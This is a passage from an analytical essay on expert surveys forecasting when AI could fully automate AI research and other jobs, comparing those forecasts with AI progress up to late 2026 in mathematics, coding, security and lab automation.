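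Even for research, originality explains only part of the delay. The theorem task requires a machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for this task was 43 years away, compared with 80 to 124 years for AI researcher in the three regions. Respondents who thought machines could do original mathematics by about 2060 must have had other reasons for expecting AI researchers to keep their advantage for several more decades. The stricter definition for jobs may be one of them.

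### Whether automated AI research would bring the other jobs with it

If machines that can do AI research will automate everything else, the other jobs should become automatable soon after. Some people conclude that AI research has to be the last job, but it could be one of the first to become fully automatable. For example, machines might be able to do AI research in 2040 and every other job by 2045.

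Once machines do AI research more cheaply than people, a laboratory can get far more of it done for the same money, and jobs that would have taken decades more to automate at the old pace can be automated within a few years. On this view, the real oddity in the survey is the gap after AI researcher, because the median waits in 2016 imply that other jobs would take about 50 years longer to automate.

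All three surveys asked some respondents, though not necessarily those with the job questions, about a strong version of this argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer each time was that the argument had an "about even" chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct. The 2016 answers were almost evenly spread:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
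|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half the respondents chose one of the top three answers and the other half chose one of the bottom two, so the median was only just "about even".

Respondents were more doubtful that change would be fast. They gave a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress two years after HLMI, and a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans by then. For 30 years after HLMI, the medians in 2023 were 80% and 60%. These numbers hardly changed between the surveys.

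Someone who gives the argument even odds can still expect a fairly long gap between the automation of AI researchers' work and that of the remaining jobs. Suppose the remaining jobs would take another 50 years at the old pace and 5 years at ten times that pace. A respondent who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect an average gap of 27.5 years. For the average to be 50 years, the remaining jobs would have to take about 91 years at the old pace. The typical answers therefore seem to leave too little room for acceleration, but people could have given them without rejecting it.

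AI progress may also accelerate less than the argument suggests, because more researchers help only if research is what holds AI back. In 2023, respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. According to the preprint, they thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have mattered most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%. Halving the number of researchers is also very different from adding thousands of automated ones. Still, the answers suggest that many respondents did not see a shortage of researchers as the main limit.

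The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to other bottlenecks. Researchers have to work toward ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The report also describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters.

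The pilot appears to be the one that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). It had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, so the percentages are very rough. The participants were also considering only the next few years, and machines that might still need some human help. But if they thought a threefold speed-up was unlikely even with such capable systems, many survey respondents understandably did not expect automated AI research to automate every other job at once.

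If respondents had put AI researcher late because they expected automated AI researchers to automate the remaining jobs, their dates for AI researcher and FAOL should have been close together. But in 2016 the European and North American groups' dates were 51 and 45 years apart, and only the Asian group's dates, which were inconsistent, were close. A few individuals may have reasoned this way, but it does not seem to be the usual reason for the ranking.

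### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations that best fit the results are that respondents knew their own work and that they read "occupation" broadly, but the surveys cannot show how much each contributed. Small changes to the questionnaire would help to find out.

| Change | Explanation it would test | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Show the four jobs in random order | Question order | AI researcher gets earlier dates when it is not in the last row |
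| Ask about "every task that AI researchers do" instead of the job | Jobs as more than sets of tasks | The dates move earlier |
| Ask for separate feasibility and adoption dates | Adoption | The feasibility dates move earlier |
| Add a research job outside AI, such as chemist | Originality | Chemist gets dates about as late as AI researcher |
| Have surgeons answer the same questions | Knowledge or pride | Surgeons rank surgeon after AI researcher |
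| Give some surgeons a detailed account of a week in AI research | Knowledge | These surgeons give later dates for AI researcher than other surgeons do |

Surgeons may expect AI in general to progress faster or slower than AI researchers expect. The order in which surgeons think AI will be able to do the four jobs would therefore be more informative than the dates they give.

The simplest change would be to randomize the order. AI Impacts could keep the original order for half of the respondents so that the results stay comparable with earlier editions. By a rough calculation from the spread of earlier answers, a survey as large as the one in 2023 would probably detect an order effect of 15 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, but could easily miss one of 5 years.

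The existing 2023 data could help test whether respondents took acceleration into account when they estimated dates for the jobs. About 80 people should have answered both the job questions and the question about the intelligence explosion argument, because the team assigned the two sets independently. If those who found the argument likely also left a shorter gap between AI researcher and FAOL than the others did, that would suggest that respondents considered acceleration. With so few people, only a large difference would be convincing.

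## How the forecasts compare with events up to late 2026

None of the forecast dates for the four named jobs has arrived, so it is too early to judge whether the forecast for AI researcher was right. But by late 2026 AI had done several of the tasks that respondents had forecast dates for, so those forecasts can be scored.

AI Impacts has run the survey a fourth time. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of this 2024 edition, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". The 2023 answers are no longer the latest, but they can be compared with one more year of events than the 2024 answers can.

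### The programming tasks

In 2016, respondents expected AI to be able to write a sorting program in Python around the second half of 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 could already do this when it came out in March 2023, at least if a system may use code it saw in training. An error of a year and a half is unremarkable for a forecast based on only 36 answers.

The evidence on the payment site, which the 2023 respondents expected by 2028, is indirect. METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by April 2026 the best systems could finish three-hour tasks 80% of the time. A simple payment site might take a developer a day or two, so that figure alone doesn't show that AI could build one. But the survey's test is easier, because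 a single success may be enough and a rich lab has almost a year to build a system for the purpose. Building the site is very probably feasible already, which would put the forecast off by no more than a year or two.

Respondents also expected AI to be able to fine-tune an open-source language model by 2028. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents worked as researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. If they did this by training the models further, they came very close to doing the task the survey described, which requires only some improvement on a measure fixed in advance.

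The forecast for the security task was more clearly wrong. Respondents expected AI to be able to find and patch a flaw in a popular open-source project by 2033, but this task too is very probably feasible already, about seven years early. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found, and *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 of them as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The count does not show who wrote the fixes, but the survey's task requires only one working patch, and a maintainer does not have to accept it.

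Forecasters who looked only one year ahead also underestimated AI's progress in computer security. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for several benchmarks with the results. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, AI scored 20 percentage points higher than the median forecaster had expected.

### The machine learning studies

The forecasts for the two research tasks are harder to judge. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine learning study by about 2035, and to run a new study and write it up by about 2042.

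Replicating a study has a known target, which suits current AI systems. In METR's 2025 pilot survey, many participants expected AI's performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take people about a day, to reach its maximum by 2027. One participant objected that RE-Bench does not seem to capture novelty and open-ended planning. Replication needs less of both than a new study does, so AI may well be able to do it by now, but a good score on day-long tasks isn't enough to show that.

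In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, so AI can already do original work on a machine learning problem when success is easy to measure. For the new study, the survey also requires a paper that a leading conference could accept. Such a paper must explain why the result matters and which objections it withstands, and a lower failure rate doesn't show that AI can do either.

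### The mathematics

Respondents in 2023 thought it would take 27 years, until about 2050, before AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, three years after the survey, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to *Live Science*, about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

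The task description rules out human input beyond the list of problems, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute hardly affects the outcome of the forecast, because one solved problem is enough and, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

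Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to do the other mathematics task, which is to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously". AI has done the proving part about two decades early, and the hundreds of solved problems make it look routine. But the description in Grace and colleagues' preprint also includes "generating the theorems to prove", and somebody had already posed each of these open problems. It is less clear whether AI can also choose theorems that a top journal would want.

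| Task | Date from the 2023 survey | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment site | By 2028 | Very probably feasible |
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Very probably feasible |
| Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | Very probably feasible |
| Replicate a machine learning study | About 2035 | Possibly feasible |
| Run a machine learning study and write the paper | About 2042 | Unclear |
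| Prove publishable theorems routinely | About 2045 | Proving done, choosing theorems unclear |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | About 2050 | Done |

### What an early arrival proves

The table may make the forecasts look less accurate than they are, because the only errors visible by 2026 are tasks that AI managed earlier than forecast. If AI becomes able to replicate studies in 2045, ten years later than forecast, the task will count as unresolved until 2035, and the error will show only after that.

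If forecasts are good, about half of events should happen before the date by which they were given a 50% chance. A fairer test is the probability that the forecast gave to the event happening by now. If the curve for the mathematics problem had the same shape as the HLMI curve, which gave 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24, the chance by September 2026 was well under 10%, but one such surprise among 39 tasks would be normal.

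A proper score would use all 39 tasks. An analyst would add up the aggregate forecast's probabilities that AI could do each task by the end of 2026, then compare the sum with the number of tasks that AI can do. If ten tasks had a 30% chance each, about three of them should be feasible. If eight are, the respondents expected progress to be slower than it was. The seven tasks in the table are not a random sample, but they include one near-certain surprise in mathematics and one probable surprise in security.

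The largest error remained in the later survey. According to Todd, the median estimate in December 2024 for when AI would solve a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 estimate. AI solved one 21 months later. The two estimates may not have been made with exactly the same method, but there is no sign that the researchers expected a solution so soon.

### Other forecasters were too slow as well

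Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027.

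Forecasters did better in Epoch AI's comparison. Their median predictions for 2025 were close to the results, except on Cybench. For FrontierMath, the median prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median prediction was 60% and the result was 72.6%. These forecasters were predicting only a year ahead and could extend a recent trend. The job forecasts covered decades, and small errors about the pace of progress grow over longer periods.

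In Todd's review, forecasts about the economy were more accurate than forecasts about capabilities. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. This does little to support the survey's late dates for jobs, because respondents were estimating when machines could do the work, which is closer to the capability questions that forecasters got wrong.

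### How much AI research machines already do

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants expected automation to proceed in three stages. AI tools would first speed up researchers, who would still have to check everything. AI would then handle parts of a project alone while people set the direction. Finally, AI would run complete cycles of research. Only this last stage would count as "unaided" in the survey's sense.

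Anthropic is somewhere in the middle stage of this path, and it has published more about its position than most companies. Its AI model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the code that the company's staff contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing that *Infobae* reported on in October. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

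METR's central estimate, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the study. The team examined internal data on models, computing and staffing, as well as employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

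The estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if they include models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. News reports have sometimes made the result sound broader than it is. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR measured improvement on tasks with clear answers.

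Even so, a doubling is a large change, and it makes one earlier forecast look low. In METR's pilot, superforecasters gave only an 8% chance of a threefold speed-up before 2029. The pilot used a different measure and covered the whole field, so a doubling at one company does not mean that the speed-up it asked about has happened.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, AI has sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. They stress that this would take much more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance does not directly increase.

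### Why a share of the work does not settle the question

The share of code written by machines can rise without machines replacing any human work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and a new tool adds 900 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. The tool now writes 90% of the code, and the engineer is as busy as before.

According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people wrote 10% of that, they would be writing over 4.5 times as much by hand as they contributed in 2024. They almost certainly write far less, because the filing describes engineers as increasingly directing and reviewing the work. But the 90% figure fits both cases, and it leaves out everything an engineer does besides writing code.

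The 26% figure is closer to the survey's question because it covers research and development as a whole, though it still combines easy and hard work. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that rate it would reach 100% in early 2028. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's data on levels of automation in a similar way and got late 2027. Both calculations assume that the last quarter of the work will be no harder to automate than the first. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the increase could slow well before the share reaches 100%.

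"Led" is also weaker than "unaided". A doctoral student may lead a project that might fail if a supervisor didn't reject two bad ideas a month. A laboratory that still needs people to make such decisions for Claude has not automated the researcher's job, however little time the decisions take.

The published figures do not cover cost, which is a separate condition. The Navier–Stokes solution shows how much cost could matter. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, as much as 440 people work in a year. At 50 cents an hour, that would be $440,000, which is a bargain for a famous problem but not for an ordinary research paper. The price of computing could therefore delay the automation of the researcher's job even after machines match researchers in quality.

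### Where AI still falls short of researchers

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026. Staff graded the answers by hand, and no model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

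The models' errors are more informative than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. A system that overrates its own work cannot easily improve by checking itself, as an unaided researcher must.

This is strong evidence against full automation at Epoch AI, but the survey question was about a different job. The survey's respondents build and test machine learning systems, while much of Epoch AI's work is analysis and writing. The "human workers" in the survey's definition could also be less able than the employees of a selective research group.

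In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested judgment directly by having models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

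The experts' labels are opinions rather than results, so a model whose answer differs from theirs might occasionally be right. But if a laboratory used these models to choose its safety projects, its choices would be almost random.

Scientists in other fields also do much of this work themselves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When working out a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to evaluate or refine it. They followed up on about a third of the AI's answers, more often when a request needed more expertise.

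This does not prove that the AI needed help, since people might follow up out of habit or because chat programs prompt them to. The study's three authors all work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. Still, AI was far from working unaided in ordinary scientific use in 2026.

The survey's conditions apply to each piece of evidence as follows.

| Evidence | Unaided | Better than people | Cheaper | Whole job |
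|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code | No, engineers direct and review | Not shown | Not shown | No, only code |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development | No, people supervise | Not shown | Not shown | No, about a quarter |
| Anthropic's models improve twice as fast | No, AI assists the staff | Not shown | Not shown | No, a measure of pace |
| Navier–Stokes solution | Disputed | Yes | Unknown | No, one problem |
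| Epoch AI's tasks | Unclear | No | Not shown | No, selected tasks |
| Choosing between research proposals | Yes | No | Almost certainly | No, one skill |

No row meets all four conditions, so on this evidence neither the job of AI researcher nor programming was fully automatable. The surveys gave no date for programming. The clearest figure is Claude's share of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic's engineers still decide what to build and check the result.

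METR's other November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that a company can come close to automating its research without meeting the survey's definition. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research and development. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

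### How far the misses weaken the forecast for the job

The same population of researchers forecast when AI would be able to do the individual tasks and the job of AI researcher, in answer to the same kinds of questions. If they misjudged how fast AI was improving, the mistake probably affected both sets of forecasts. Their error on mathematics is especially relevant because five of the six tasks they expected to take longest resembled research. Anyone who forecast a late date for AI researcher because they thought machines would take decades to have original ideas has lost much of the support for that view.

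Suppose a reader in 2023 thought it equally likely that researchers had judged the pace of AI about right and that they had badly underestimated it. Suppose also that the chance of AI solving a famous mathematics problem by 2026 was 5% in the first case and 25% in the second. The Navier–Stokes solution would then raise the probability that researchers had badly underestimated the pace from 50% to 83% (0.25 / 0.30). The hundreds of other solved problems add less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because most of them came from the same advances.

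But forecasters who underestimated AI in mathematics did not necessarily underestimate it in AI research. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Testing an idea for a better model takes much longer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as one of the bottlenecks. Progress could be very fast where results are quick to check and much slower elsewhere.

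Defenders of the late date can also point out that a job can be automated only when its last essential part can be. Suppose AI research had ten parts, and respondents expected AI to be able to do nine of them by 2040 and the tenth in 2080. If AI became able to do all nine in 2026, the respondents would have been wrong about those parts but could still be right about the job. Judgment about what is worth studying could well be the tenth part. The newer models' failure to improve on *TASTE* fits this argument.

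The slowness of the last part does not fully justify the late date. HLMI, which respondents expected by 2047, also includes that part, so by the researchers' own estimates its slowness can justify a date in the 2040s, but hardly one near the end of the century. The faster pace that METR measured would also bring the last part closer, if it helps with judgment and not just with code.

Lifland and colleagues go much further and expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition covers the whole job and sets a higher standard of quality than the survey's. Their date is about 28 years before even the earliest plausible date from the 2023 survey.

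Lifland and colleagues' forecast depends partly on how good AI's research judgment already is. In the typical run of their model that matches METR's estimate, AI had the judgment of a median researcher by September 2026. In *TASTE*, however, models score near chance where people reach 77%. Lifland and colleagues infer judgment from the speed of progress, while *TASTE* tests it on safety proposals, but the two results are still hard to reconcile. Less than three months before the METR report, even the team's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%, so their model is a weak basis for naming a particular year.

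The misses therefore justify moving the survey's date for the AI researcher job earlier, probably by decades, but they don't show that the job will be automatable in 2027. Better scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks would now add little to the case for an early date, but the case would be much stronger if models could reliably pick the better of two research proposals or meet Epoch AI's standard without help.
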